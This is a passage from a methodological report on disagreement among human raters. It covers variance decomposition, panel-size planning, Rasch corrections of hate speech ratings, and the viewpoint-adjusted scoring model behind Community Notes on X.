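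This is a strong result, but it does not show that demographics predict ratings well. The survey includes two psychological questionnaires on emotional reactivity and mood, which come close to asking people in advance how strongly they will respond. Raters also agreed unusually little on arousal, which leaves more variation for differences between raters to explain. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.145 for arousal and 0.468 for valence, the pleasantness of the response. The posts probably explain more of the variance in valence, so the rater's share may be smaller there.

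Giving language models the same information about raters improves their predictions only slightly. Hu and Collier found in 2024 that on the irony ratings, where persona variables explain 9% of the variance, describing the rater to six models raised the R-squared of their predictions by only one percentage point on average. On the news data, descriptions improved accuracy by up to 7%, but the models still predicted the exact arousal rating only about 40% of the time. With 32 of the rater's earlier ratings in the prompt, accuracy reached 44.4%, and the description still helped a little.

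In the iNews regressions, 68.3% of the variance in arousal remains unexplained even with an intercept for every rater. Some of it comes from raters' stable reactions to particular content, such as one person's distress at any story about children, and some is noise. The regressions cannot separate the two.

### Separating stable reactions from noise

The emoji study by Sadab and Sakhawat can partly separate a rater's stable reaction to a sentence from random error, because each of its three raters scored eight summaries of every sentence. If one rater scores all eight summaries of a sentence low and the others do not, that is probably not a slip. Sadab and Sakhawat treated the language models as fixed and divided the remaining variance among the random factors. The rater accounted for 29.1%, the interaction between rater and sentence for 22.9%, and the sentence for 7.3%. The residual, which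 includes noise and any stable reaction a rater has to one particular summary, accounted for 32.6%. Interactions involving the language models made up the rest.

Some of the differences between raters have an identifiable cause. One rater's score rose by 0.33 points for each additional emoji in a summary and another's by 0.09, while the third's barely changed. The first rater also ranked the language models almost exactly by output length. Averaging the panel's scores hides this difference in taste, and adjusting for each rater's general leniency would not remove it.

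These percentages are imprecise because three people provide very little information about how much raters vary. The raters' mean scores were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.76 points. If rater means follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation runs from 0.4 to 4.8 points. The upper end is impossible on a 5-point scale, and at the lower end the rater's share of the variation would be about 10% instead of 29%. The interval runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate with 3 raters, from 0.80 to 1.34 times with 30, and from 0.88 to 1.16 times with 100. Adding sentences instead of raters would not narrow the interval much.

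Repeat ratings measure noise more directly. When a rater scores the same item twice, her leniency, the item's quality and her stable reaction to the item cancel in the difference between the two scores, so the noise variance is half the variance of that difference. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) builds a statistical framework around this idea. In its model, a label depends on the raters' shared understanding of the item, the individual rater's own stable reading of it, the item's difficulty, the rater's general tendencies and passing influences such as fatigue.

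They applied the framework to 500 pairs of sentences. Four raters decided whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and they explained their answers. Two months later the same four people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written it. Chew and colleagues fitted three logistic mixed models to these data, with all variances on the hidden logistic scale:

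- For errors relative to the consensus label, the variance was 0.55 for items, 0.09 for raters and 0.05 for the round of labeling.
- For cases in which raters later rejected their own answers, it was 1.41 for raters and close to zero for items.
- For approval of anyone's answer, it was 1.16 for the judge, 0.94 for the item, 0.02 for the person who wrote the label and 0.23 for particular pairs of writer and judge.

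The estimates from Chew and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that disagreement on this task mostly reflects stable differences between people. None of the three models has a term for a rater's stable reaction to an item, so none separates that reaction from noise. They do estimate an interaction for which people approve of each other's answers, but it includes people judging themselves, and the model has no term for favoring one's own answers. The "round" term seems to be one shift per round shared by all four raters, which would not capture one person's fatigue.

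The large rater variance for self-rejection is also ambiguous. At the estimated values, a typical rater rejects about 7% of her own answers, a rater one standard deviation below average rejects 2%, and a rater one standard deviation above rejects 21%. A rater with a high rate could be inconsistent, perhaps because her preferences were weak, or she could be a strict judge who rejects many answers, including her own. In the model of all approvals, judges differ a lot and writers hardly at all, which favors strictness. Chew and colleagues also expect that in a task where people hold different truths, the variances for writers and for pairs will far exceed the variance for items. Here those two variances add up to 0.25, compared with 0.94 for items.

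The table compares the three decompositions. The one for the sentence pairs uses the model of approvals and adds the fixed logistic noise variance of 3.29.

| Source of variation | News arousal | Emoji summaries | Approval of sentence labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 13% | 7% | 17% |
| Rater's general tendency | 19% | 29% | 21% |
| Rater-item interaction | in the residual | 23% | in the residual |
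| Other interactions and effects | not in the model | 8% | 4% |
| Residual | 68% | 33% | 58% |
| Number of raters | 291 | 3 | 4 |

In all three, the rater accounts for more variance than the item. Only the news figure comes from enough raters to estimate reliably how much they differ.

### Working out the size of a panel

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in a 1972 book, uses variance components to forecast how reliable a panel of any size would be. For the emoji study, the generalizability coefficient is

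G = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛᵣ/R + σ²ₛₚ/P + σ²ₑ/(R × P))

R is the number of raters and P the number of sentences. σ²ₛ is the variance from real differences between the language models, σ²ₛᵣ from raters' differing tastes in models, and σ²ₛₚ from models' differing success on particular sentences; σ²ₑ is the residual variance. G is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that comes from real differences between them. If G were 1, another panel rating other sentences would give the same scores, apart from a constant shift.

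The analysis of variance that Sadab and Sakhawat report implies values of about 0.0119, 0.0676, 0.09 and 0.636. With 290 sentences and 3 raters,

G = 0.0119 / (0.0119 + 0.0225 + 0.0003 + 0.0007) = 0.34

and with 27 raters,

G = 0.0119 / (0.0119 + 0.0025 + 0.0003 + 0.0001) = 0.80

A common threshold for adequate reliability (G) is 0.8, and Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that reaching 0.9 would take 70 raters. With only three raters, G would be 0.35 even with unlimited sentences, because adding sentences does not reduce the variance from differences in the raters' tastes, which is 0.0225 after dividing by three.

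The formula omits the raters' general leniency, the second-largest component in the emoji study after the residual, because every rater scored every language model. Leniency therefore raises all the models' averages equally. If each model had its own panel of three, leniency would no longer cancel, and G would fall to about 0.05. Having the same people rate every model thus improves reliability without requiring more ratings.

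These forecasts are too optimistic. The value of 0.0119 matches the raw variance of the models' average scores, which includes variance from the raters' differing tastes. If the eight models were equally good, three raters with tastes this different would produce a variance of about 0.023 by chance, which is more than the observed 0.0119. An unbiased estimate of the real variance between models is therefore zero. The forecast of 27 raters would be enough only if the real differences between models were as large as the observed ones.

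A safer method is to decide which difference matters and recruit enough raters to detect it. The standard error of the difference between two models is about 0.22 points with 3 raters and 0.08 with 27. The gap between the best and worst of the eight models was 0.34 points, so 3 raters could hardly distinguish even those two.

### Splitting a budget between items and raters

With a fixed budget, collecting more ratings per item means rating fewer items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn et al., 2025) simulated this tradeoff for budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 ratings per item. It based the simulations on five sets of labels: toxicity ratings of social media comments, DICES-350, the cross-cultural offensiveness dataset D3code, and answers to two questions about job-related tweets.

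Each simulation starts by giving every item its own probabilities for the possible answers, such as 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic". Simulated raters and model A both answer according to those probabilities. Model B mixes those probabilities with random ones, which make up 10% to 40% of the mixture. The program then scores both models against the raters and tests whether A is significantly better. Since A is better, a good design should need few ratings to show a significant difference.

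For every dataset, at least one of the four metrics detected the difference with 1,000 ratings or fewer, almost always with more than 10 ratings per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google's summary, Korn and Welty (2026) write that the usual one to five raters are often too few, and that around 1,000 ratings are enough for highly reproducible results. Whether that budget is enough depends on choosing a suitable metric. They recommend more items for measuring accuracy against the majority vote, and more raters for metrics that compare the whole distribution of answers.

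The number of raters needed depends on the metric. If 70% of people would call a comment toxic, a majority of a 5-person panel will do so 84% of the time, and a majority of an 11-person panel 92% of the time. The six extra raters rarely change the label, so their ratings may be more useful on new comments. But 5 raters estimate the 70% figure with a standard error of 20 percentage points. With 40 raters, the standard error falls to 7 points, which is small enough to penalize a model that predicts 50%.

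Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, ran similar simulations for numerical scores and found that many more ratings were needed. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 ratings per item to separate two models by mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's score and the raters' mean. That is 25,000 ratings, a size they describe as rare in practice. For a fixed budget, they found that as many as 100 ratings per item could help. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the raters, it was better to have more items. The gaps between models in these simulations were different from those in *Forest vs Tree*, and nearly equal models always take more data to separate.

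In contrast, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were consistently more stable when a study used one rating for each document than two ratings for each of half as many documents. The experiment had only three ratings per document to draw from, so it could not test panels of 10 or 100. It also measured the stability of a ranking, for which the full distribution of opinion matters less.

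Two features of the simulations favor large panels. First, Model B's errors are spread evenly over the items, so a handful of items is enough to reveal them. A real chatbot may do well on most topics but badly on medical questions, and a test with few items could miss that weakness. Second, each simulated model gives as many answers per item as there are raters, so some of the benefit of larger panels comes from measuring the models' own randomness more precisely. A project could get that part of the benefit much more cheaply by sampling more outputs than by hiring more people.

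### When the same people rate many items

The simulations so far treat all ratings as independent, as if each person rated only one item. For the DICES-350 ratings, that assumption would understate the standard error of a difference between two racial groups by a factor of nearly eight.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied this problem by resampling real ratings instead of generating them from a formula. They used three schemes:

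- **Independent raters.** The program draws items at random and then, separately for each item, draws from the people who rated it. It does not track anyone across items.
- **One panel.** The program draws items and a panel of raters, and uses that panel's answers on every item. This requires a dataset such as DICES-350, in which everyone rated everything.
- **Batches.** The program draws groups of items that the same people rated, then items and raters within each group. This fits the toxicity data, in which raters labeled comments in batches of 20.

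As before, model A imitates the raters and model B is a copy with some answers replaced at random. The table gives the smallest budget that produced a significant difference when the program replaced 30% of the answers, with the best number of ratings per item in parentheses. Jensen-Shannon distance measures how far apart two distributions of answers are.

| Metric | DICES, independent | DICES, one panel | Toxicity, independent | Toxicity, batches |
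|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Precision | 50,000 (1) | not reached | 1,000 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Mean absolute error | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |
| Item-by-item wins | 1,000 (100) | 1,000 (100) | 500 (4) | 2,500 (4) |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) | 500 (10) | 1,000 (10) |

Tracking raters across items made the differences between models harder to detect. On the toxicity data, the number of ratings required rose by a factor of two to five. On DICES it often stayed at the same step of the grid, but the p-values were higher, and the best panel for two of the metrics grew from 40 raters to 100. The effect was larger when the models were more similar. When the program altered only 20% of the answers, detecting the difference in accuracy on DICES took 25,000 ratings with independent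 raters, and 50,000 were not enough with one panel.

Pandita and colleagues advise people who build evaluation datasets to seriously consider using more raters per item, but they do not recommend a single number. On DICES and D3code, their best panels for measures of the full distribution mostly had between 40 and 100 raters. They tried no panel larger than 100, so the best size may be higher. But at 100 ratings per item, 1,000 ratings cover only ten conversations, which is too few for a safety test that should cover many kinds of harm.

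The much smaller panel sizes for the toxicity data are probably misleading. Each comment has only about five ratings, so drawing 20 raters for a batch repeats the same few people. When Pandita and colleagues reduced DICES to five raters and repeated the analysis, the results resembled those for toxicity. They acknowledge that resampling a small pool is an imperfect substitute for recruiting a large one.

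They leave comparisons between demographic groups to future work. For a difference in average severity, a standard power calculation gives a rough answer. If each person rates enough items that noise is negligible, an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% level requires about

raters per group = 16 × (standard deviation between raters / gap)²

In the first section's worked example, raters within a group have a standard deviation of 0.4 points and the two groups are 0.4 points apart, so 16 raters per group would be enough to detect that gap reliably. A gap of 0.1 points would require about 256 per group. DICES-350 has 21 to 25 people in each of its four largest racial groups, so it can reliably detect a gap between two of them only if the gap is at least about 0.8 times the standard deviation among raters.

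## Hate speech ratings: correcting for severe and lenient raters

Some projects treat differences between raters as a distortion and remove them before training a model. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) did this for hate speech in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*. They recruited 11,143 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They wanted a continuous score, from supportive comments to calls for genocide, that would not depend on which raters read a comment.

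Kennedy and colleagues measured hate speech with ten questions, most with five ordered answers. Nine cover sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, status, dehumanization, violence, genocide, and whether the comment attacks or defends a group. The tenth asks directly whether the comment is hate speech. Raters also marked which identity groups a comment targeted. They skipped most of the questions if they saw no targeted group.

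### The many-facet Rasch model

To combine the answers, Kennedy and colleagues used the many-facet Rasch model, which extends Rasch's model of test answers to tests that people mark. The "facets" here are the comment, the question and the rater. For any two adjacent answers, k − 1 and k,

log [P(answer k) / P(answer k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

- θ is the hatefulness of the comment.
- δ is the difficulty of the question, meaning how hateful a comment must be before raters choose the higher answers. The estimates run from −2.62 for sentiment to 3.11 for genocide.
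- α is the severity of the rater.
- τₖ is the threshold for moving from answer k − 1 to answer k. Thresholds can differ between questions.

"Severity" comes from exam marking, where a severe marker gives low marks. A severe rater in this model therefore tends to rate comments as less hateful than a lenient rater does. The DICES section uses the term the opposite way, for raters who marked more conversations unsafe. Each extra unit of severity divides the odds that a rater chooses the higher of two adjacent answers by about 2.7.

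The table gives the average answer the model predicts from each of two raters on the dehumanization question, which is scored from 0 to 4 and has a difficulty of about 0.6. The raters and the thresholds (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5) are invented for this example.

| Hatefulness of the comment | Lenient rater (severity −1) | Severe rater (severity +1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.00 | 0.52 | 1.48 |
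| 1.6 | 3.48 | 2.00 | 1.48 |
| 4.6 | 3.97 | 3.79 | 0.18 |

Suppose lenient raters give one comment an average of 3.5 and severe raters give another 2.0. The model estimates a hatefulness of about 1.6 for both comments. If the 2.0 had come from lenient raters, the estimate would be −0.4. Subtracting a fixed number of points from each rater's scores would not work as well, because the gap between lenient and severe raters almost disappears near the top of the scale, where both have little room to score higher (last row).

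Kennedy and colleagues estimate each rater's severity as a fixed effect, without shrinkage. The model has no rater slopes and no term for demographic groups. If one group sees more hate in all comments, that difference becomes part of its members' individual severities, and the correction removes it with the rest of their severity.

### Linking raters and excluding some of them

Each worker rated 26 comments. Twenty came from the main pool, where each comment went to four workers, and six came from a small reference set that the team chose to represent different levels of hatefulness. Each reference comment received 500 to 1,200 ratings. The shared comments connected all the workers and comments in a single network, with no two points more than six links apart. This puts all the workers' severities on a common scale.

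Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94 for both the comment scores and the rater severities, which means only about 6% of the variance in the estimates is error. The true reliabilities are probably lower, because the model treats a rater's ten answers about a comment as independent. If she misses the sarcasm in a comment, most of her answers about it will shift together. They acknowledge that a model that bundles these answers would estimate reliability more accurately.

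They judge data quality by whether each rater is consistent, not by whether raters agree, since the model predicts that people with different severities will answer differently. Their measure of consistency, the infit mean-square, divides a rater's squared departures from the model's predictions by the amount of random variation the model expects. A value of 1 is ideal. Higher values indicate erratic answers, and values well below 1 suggest that someone kept choosing the same options.

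Kennedy and colleagues excluded raters with an infit above 1.9 or below 0.37. They also excluded raters who saw an identity group targeted in fewer than 20% of comments, since at least 23% of the comments in every batch targeted one. These two rules excluded 24% of the raters. Further filters, including completion time and location, raised the total excluded to 31.6% and left 7,619 raters. Later accounts of the data give different counts. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, report 8,472 raters and 39,565 comments after all exclusions, while *Measuring Hate Speech*, a catalogue entry for the released data, lists 7,912 raters.

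One filter removed raters with extreme severities. This is odd in a project that uses a model to correct for severity, although some of those raters may have clicked the same answer throughout.

The infit rule can also exclude raters who misfit the model because they react consistently to particular topics. Suppose a rater follows the model in the worked example exactly, except that her severity is 1.2 units above her average for half the comments and 1.2 below it for the rest. For comments near the middle of the scale, her infit would be about 1.9, right at the limit for exclusion. Because infit summarizes all her answers in one number, it cannot show whether she was careless or had a strong and stable view about one kind of comment.

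### Training a network on the corrected scores

Kennedy and colleagues then trained neural networks to score new comments. One version predicts the corrected score directly from the text. It needs no information about raters, because the Rasch model has already removed their severity from the score.

The other version takes a comment's text and one rater's estimated severity, and predicts that rater's answers to the ten questions. Each review is a separate training example, so the same comment might appear four times, with severities of 0.9, −0.1, −0.5 and 1.2 and four different sets of answers. The network can then learn how answers change with the rater's severity. A Rasch model with fixed question difficulties converts the predicted answers into a score. Because severity is an input, a developer can also use the network to predict how a lenient or a severe rater would answer.

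In cross-validation, the best networks of both kinds had a correlation of 0.84 with the corrected score. Google's Perspective toxicity model, rescaled to fit the same data, reached 0.66. The comparison favors the new networks because only they trained on this score. More importantly, the correlations measure how well a network reproduces the corrected score. If the correction leaves some rater effects in the score, the networks can learn them too, and the correlation will not reveal them.

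### When severity depends on the target

The Rasch equation gives each rater a single severity, α, for all ten questions and for comments about every group. Psychometricians test this assumption of constant severity by looking for differential rater functioning, where the severity of a rater or group of raters changes with some feature of what they are rating.

Chris Kennedy and Claudia von Vacano, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, also worked on a follow-up that tested whether severity changes with the target of a comment. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) begins with a reference comment that insults a Black woman. Black raters found it more disrespectful, insulting, humiliating and hateful than White raters did, but the two groups gave similar answers about violence. Severity could also vary by question, or a constant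 difference in severity could produce the same pattern, because the groups have little room to differ about violence if hardly anyone sees it in the comment.

For a more general test, Sachdeva and colleagues fitted one Rasch model to 19,686 ratings of comments that targeted Black people and another to 7,333 ratings of comments that targeted White people. They held the question difficulties constant, so that each rater had two severities on a common scale. They then calculated a "lean" for the 4,276 raters who had rated both kinds of comment:

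lean = severity for White-targeting comments − severity for Black-targeting comments

A positive lean means the rater sees hate more readily when the target is Black. The median lean was 0.35 for Black raters and −0.03 for White raters (p = 0.00013). Exponentiating these medians gives 1.42 and 0.97, which are multipliers on the odds of choosing the higher of two adjacent answers. Sachdeva and colleagues describe Black raters as 1.42 times "more likely" to see hateful content in comments about Black people, but 1.42 is not a ratio of probabilities. In the worked example, a shift of 0.35 moves a rating by about 0.3 points on a five-answer question near the middle of the scale.

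Individual leans varied widely within both groups, partly because each person had rated an average of at most about six of these comments. Leans also differed by traits other than race. Liberals leaned further toward seeing hate in comments about Black people than conservatives did, and women leaned further than men.

The data can establish only the difference between Black and White raters, about 0.38. The White raters' median is almost zero, but they may still have judged the two kinds of comment by different standards. Within each fit, adding the same amount to every comment's hatefulness and every rater's severity leaves the predictions unchanged, so analysts usually fix the scale by setting the average severity to zero. If the whole pool were less likely to recognize hate against one group, the comments about that group would get lower scores, and no rater would look unusual.

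Sachdeva and colleagues also fitted a single model to 55,603 ratings of comments that targeted any racial group, adding a term for each combination of the rater's race and the target's race:

log [P(answer k) / P(answer k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ + μ(rater's race, target's race)

With eight categories for each, this adds 64 terms. Most groups were more likely to see hate in comments about their own race. The effect was statistically significant for White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters, but not for Latine raters, although they had rated many comments. The p-values are probably too small, because the model treats a rater's repeated reactions to comments about the same target as independent. The comparison of median leans avoids this problem by using one number per rater.

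Another weakness is that the raters themselves decided whom each comment targeted, and they agreed only moderately. If Black raters are more likely to mark a comment as anti-Black when they find it hateful, some of the apparent difference in severity could come from how raters sorted the comments by target.

Severity can also vary with what raters think of the target group. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) asked 857 American adults to rate a typical member of each of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and liberals, on friendliness, helpfulness, violence and intelligence. The participants then judged whether each of 56 posts, seven about each group, was hate speech. Expert annotators had disagreed about all of the posts. A separate Rasch model for each group estimated each participant's tendency to label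 posts about that group as hate speech.

People saw more hate in posts about groups they considered more intelligent. Each extra point on the 8-point intelligence scale was associated with a 0.07-unit increase in the tendency to label posts as hate, or about 0.5 units across the whole scale. The combined rating for friendliness, helpfulness and lack of violence had no significant effect. Each person's estimated tendency is crude because it is based on only seven yes-or-no answers. Part of the association may also come from stable differences between people, if those who consider every group intelligent also label more posts as hate regardless of the target. Fitting a separate model for each target allows a rater's severity to vary between targets, but does not by itself show why it varies.

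### What a single correction leaves in the scores

If a rater's severity depends on the target of the comment, a single estimate for that rater averages over the targets. Suppose a Black rater has a severity of −0.35 for comments about Black people and 0 for all others, and she rates equal numbers of each. The model estimates her severity at about −0.175. After the correction, her answers still push the scores of comments about Black people up by 0.175, and they now push the scores of other comments down by the same amount. If she is one of four raters with equal influence, each error shrinks to about 0.04. If all four raters share her pattern, it stays at 0.175. The corrected score therefore still depends on who read the comment, which is what Kennedy and colleagues wanted to prevent. More ratings from the same people would make the estimates of average severity more precise but would not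 remove the errors caused by differences in severity between targets.

A model can remove the interaction only if it includes a term for it. Analysts can estimate a separate severity for each target, or they can learn a viewpoint dimension from the ratings and remove that, as Community Notes does when it scores fact-checking notes on X. In 2020, Kennedy and colleagues proposed identifying and correcting such differences in future work. In 2022, Sachdeva and colleagues declined to call them bias, because hate speech has no agreed true label to measure errors against.

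Removing the interaction could also discard knowledge. Members of a targeted group may recognize a coded insult that other raters miss. Subtracting their extra sensitivity would move their answers toward those of the raters who missed it. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity* that raters who identify with the subjects of comments can give more nuanced ratings than randomly chosen raters. Such knowledge can also lower a rating. Sachdeva and colleagues note that outsiders may mistake a group's reclaimed slurs for hate speech. If members see more hate in some comments and less in others, a single shift for each group and target will average out much of what they know.

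Kennedy and colleagues addressed one gap in raters' knowledge before any modeling by underlining obscure slurs on the rating page and displaying a note on which group each word might insult. Informing raters keeps that knowledge in the ratings, whereas a statistical correction can only subtract its effect.

Some differences between raters are better candidates for removal. If people overlook hate against a group because they consider its members unintelligent, as the 2021 results may suggest, few developers would want to keep that pattern in the labels. But the Rasch equation represents prejudice and knowledge the same way, as a severity that changes with the target. Sachdeva and colleagues choose between them on ethical grounds. They value sensitivity that protects marginalized groups, reject sensitivity that supports white supremacy, and suggest interventions to bring majority raters' sensitivity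 closer to that of minority raters.

Analysts can also keep more than one score per comment. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) had ten people label 3,000 social media comments on immigration as racist or not. Each person called between 379 and 1,575 comments racist, a range that differences in severity could partly explain. But their model, which estimates the number of scales from the data, sorted the raters into two clusters with separate scales of racism. It gives each comment a score from both clusters instead of correcting one toward the other. The two scales had a correlation of 0.60, so the clusters ranked many comments differently, and they disagreed mostly about politically charged language. Ten raters are too few to estimate how common either view is.

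## Community Notes: scoring a note after removing the raters' viewpoint

A single severity per rater cannot correct for people who judge some content harshly and other content leniently. Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter), faces this problem. Volunteers write short notes to correct or add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. People tend to rate notes from their own political side as helpful, so a plain average would partly measure which side gave more ratings. X estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and removes its effect. It shows a note to the public only if the helpfulness score that remains is high enough.

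Twitter began the project in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), Meta initially built its own system on X's open-source algorithm.

### The model

The Twitter team of Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model that X still uses as its base. A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0, and

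predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the global mean.
- iᵤ is the rater's intercept, meaning her general leniency.
- iₙ is the note's intercept, meaning its helpfulness after the model accounts for leniency and viewpoint.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the rater's factor and the note's factor, which place both on one scale of viewpoints.

The product of the rater's factor and the note's factor is a one-dimensional rater-item interaction. It raises the predicted rating when the two factors have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

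Suppose the global mean is 0.2 and a note has an intercept of 0.1 and a factor of 1. Six people with intercepts of zero rate it. Five have a factor of +0.3, so the model predicts a rating of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6 for each of them. The sixth has a factor of −0.3, so the prediction is 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0. The average predicted rating is 0.5, but the note stays hidden because X compares its intercept of 0.1, not this average, with a threshold of 0.40. If five raters had a factor of −0.3 and one had +0.3, the average would be 0.1, but the note's intercept would be the same.

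X gives the model no party labels. Raters who judge the same notes similarly get similar factors, and raters who usually disagree get factors of opposite sign. The model therefore removes a group effect without anyone labeling the groups. The main division it finds seems to be political. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites a study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti that compared X's factor with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that it aligned with a left-right scale.

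As with the hate speech scores, the ratings do not determine where zero lies on the scale. Adding 0.1 to every rater's factor and subtracting 0.1 times the note's factor from every note's intercept would lower the intercept in the example from 0.1 to 0 without changing any prediction. The fitting procedure sets the zero point by favoring small values, so a factor of zero need not be the political midpoint of X's users or of any country.

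### The heavier penalty on intercepts

The procedure minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on the size of each term. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. It pulls estimates toward zero, much as partial pooling does, and is five times as strong for intercepts as for factors.

This matters most when support comes from one side. Suppose everyone who has rated a note has a factor of 0.6, and they all rate it 0.6 higher than the global mean and their leniency would predict. The model could attribute the extra 0.6 to the note's intercept or to the match in viewpoint, with an equally good fit. If both penalties were 0.03, the split with the smallest total penalty would put about 0.44 in the intercept, and X would show the note. With the actual penalties, the model attributes most of the support to viewpoint, so the intercept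 gets about 0.21 and the note stays hidden. If an equal number of raters with a factor of −0.6 then like the note just as much, viewpoint can't explain both groups' ratings, and the intercept rises to nearly 0.6.

In the 2022 version, a note with an intercept of −0.08 or less counted as not helpful, and one between the two thresholds needed more ratings. The team fitted the model twice, and between fits they dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time or who had written poorly rated notes. These filters removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings. The model allows for disagreement due to viewpoint, but the 66% test can remove raters because of that same disagreement.

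### The Birdwatch evaluation

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on Twitter users who were not part of Birdwatch. They randomly assigned people to see a tweet alone or with its note, then asked these people whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. A separate group saw the tweet with its note and rated how helpful the note was.

The December 2021 survey had 7,387 respondents and 38 notes. People who saw notes chosen by the factor model were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note. People who saw notes chosen by Birdwatch's original rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful, were 22% less likely to agree. Democrats rated the model's choices about 3 percentage points more helpful than those of the baseline methods, and Republicans rated them about 10 points more helpful.

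In an April 2022 survey of 15,935 respondents covering 46 notes, the notes reduced agreement by 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the notes helpful. In a separate experiment during normal use of Twitter, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

The December figure of 41% is probably too high, because the team used that survey to choose among several algorithms, and the algorithm that scores best in such a comparison usually does so partly by chance. The April figure may be too low for the notes that Twitter displayed, because the sample also included notes that scored below the display threshold. The comparison with majority voting comes only from December, so it has not had the same independent check.

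The survey also measured whether notes were persuasive, not whether they were true, and a convincing false note would reduce agreement with a tweet too. The notes had no significant effect when the team asked whether the tweet was accurate instead of whether respondents agreed with its claim. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept a factual correction but still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth.

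### Agreement across viewpoints is not truth

The model removes errors that follow the raters' viewpoints, but not errors that both sides share. If most people on the left and the right believe the same myth about a medicine, a note that repeats the myth can get a high intercept. An accurate note that one side rejects will get a low one. Like the Rasch model, the factor model cannot separate knowledge from bias. Separating them would take experiments on why partisans rate differently.

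Wojcik and colleagues accepted that the rule would hide some good notes because showing bad ones could harm the community and Twitter's reputation. A majority rule would also be vulnerable to coordinated voting, and a large faction could use it to publish notes without anyone else's support. They wanted notes that are informative and also persuade people who are not already inclined to agree, which a well-sourced note can fail to do if its tone is combative. Trust was also a concern, since about 70% of Republicans in a survey they cite thought that fact-checkers favor one side. These are good reasons to require broad agreement before publication, but broad agreement is not a test of accuracy. Wojcik and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees a minimum level of accuracy, and that the rule could fail to surface good notes on the most divisive topics.

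Evidence on accuracy is limited. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to support the view that X displays accurate notes. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, asked ten outside evaluators to judge 80 notes from before Community Notes replaced majority voting in February 2022 and 80 from after. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.155), and the evaluators judged helpfulness, not accuracy.

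Checking only displayed notes also leaves out the accurate notes that X hides. In Chuai and colleagues' data, only 10% of 437,396 notes ever appeared publicly. Some stay hidden because too few people rate them. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of all notes, but the typical Greek note had only 19 ratings, compared with 37 for the typical note overall. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the publication rate for Greek notes was 11.7%.

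### Whether one dimension is enough

A single factor can represent only one kind of disagreement. Wojcik and colleagues used one because their dataset was small and a second factor barely improved predictions, though they expected to add more as the number of contributors grew. X's system now includes separate models for topics and groups of users, but each still uses one factor.

Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the base model to the public data from June 2026, which contained 212.9 million usable ratings of 2.3 million notes by 1.1 million people. They held out 2% of the ratings and measured how well models with different numbers of factors predicted them. X keeps only its latest release online, so they ran the full comparison on a smaller release from July. The table gives the typical prediction error on the scale from 0 to 1.

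| Viewpoint factors | June 2026 data | July 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.376 | 0.377 |
| One | 0.294 | 0.309 |
| Two | 0.278 | 0.290 |
| Three | not completed | 0.289 |

In the July data, the first factor reduces the mean squared error by about a third and the second by another 12%, while the third barely reduces it further. One factor therefore captures most of the predictable disagreement.

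The second factor captures more than a note's topic, because it helps predict ratings on topics left out when raters' positions were estimated. Andreou and Sirivianos estimated those positions without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, then used them to predict ratings on both subjects. Adding the second factor reduced the error from 0.335 to 0.271 for COVID and from 0.352 to 0.282 for Ukraine.

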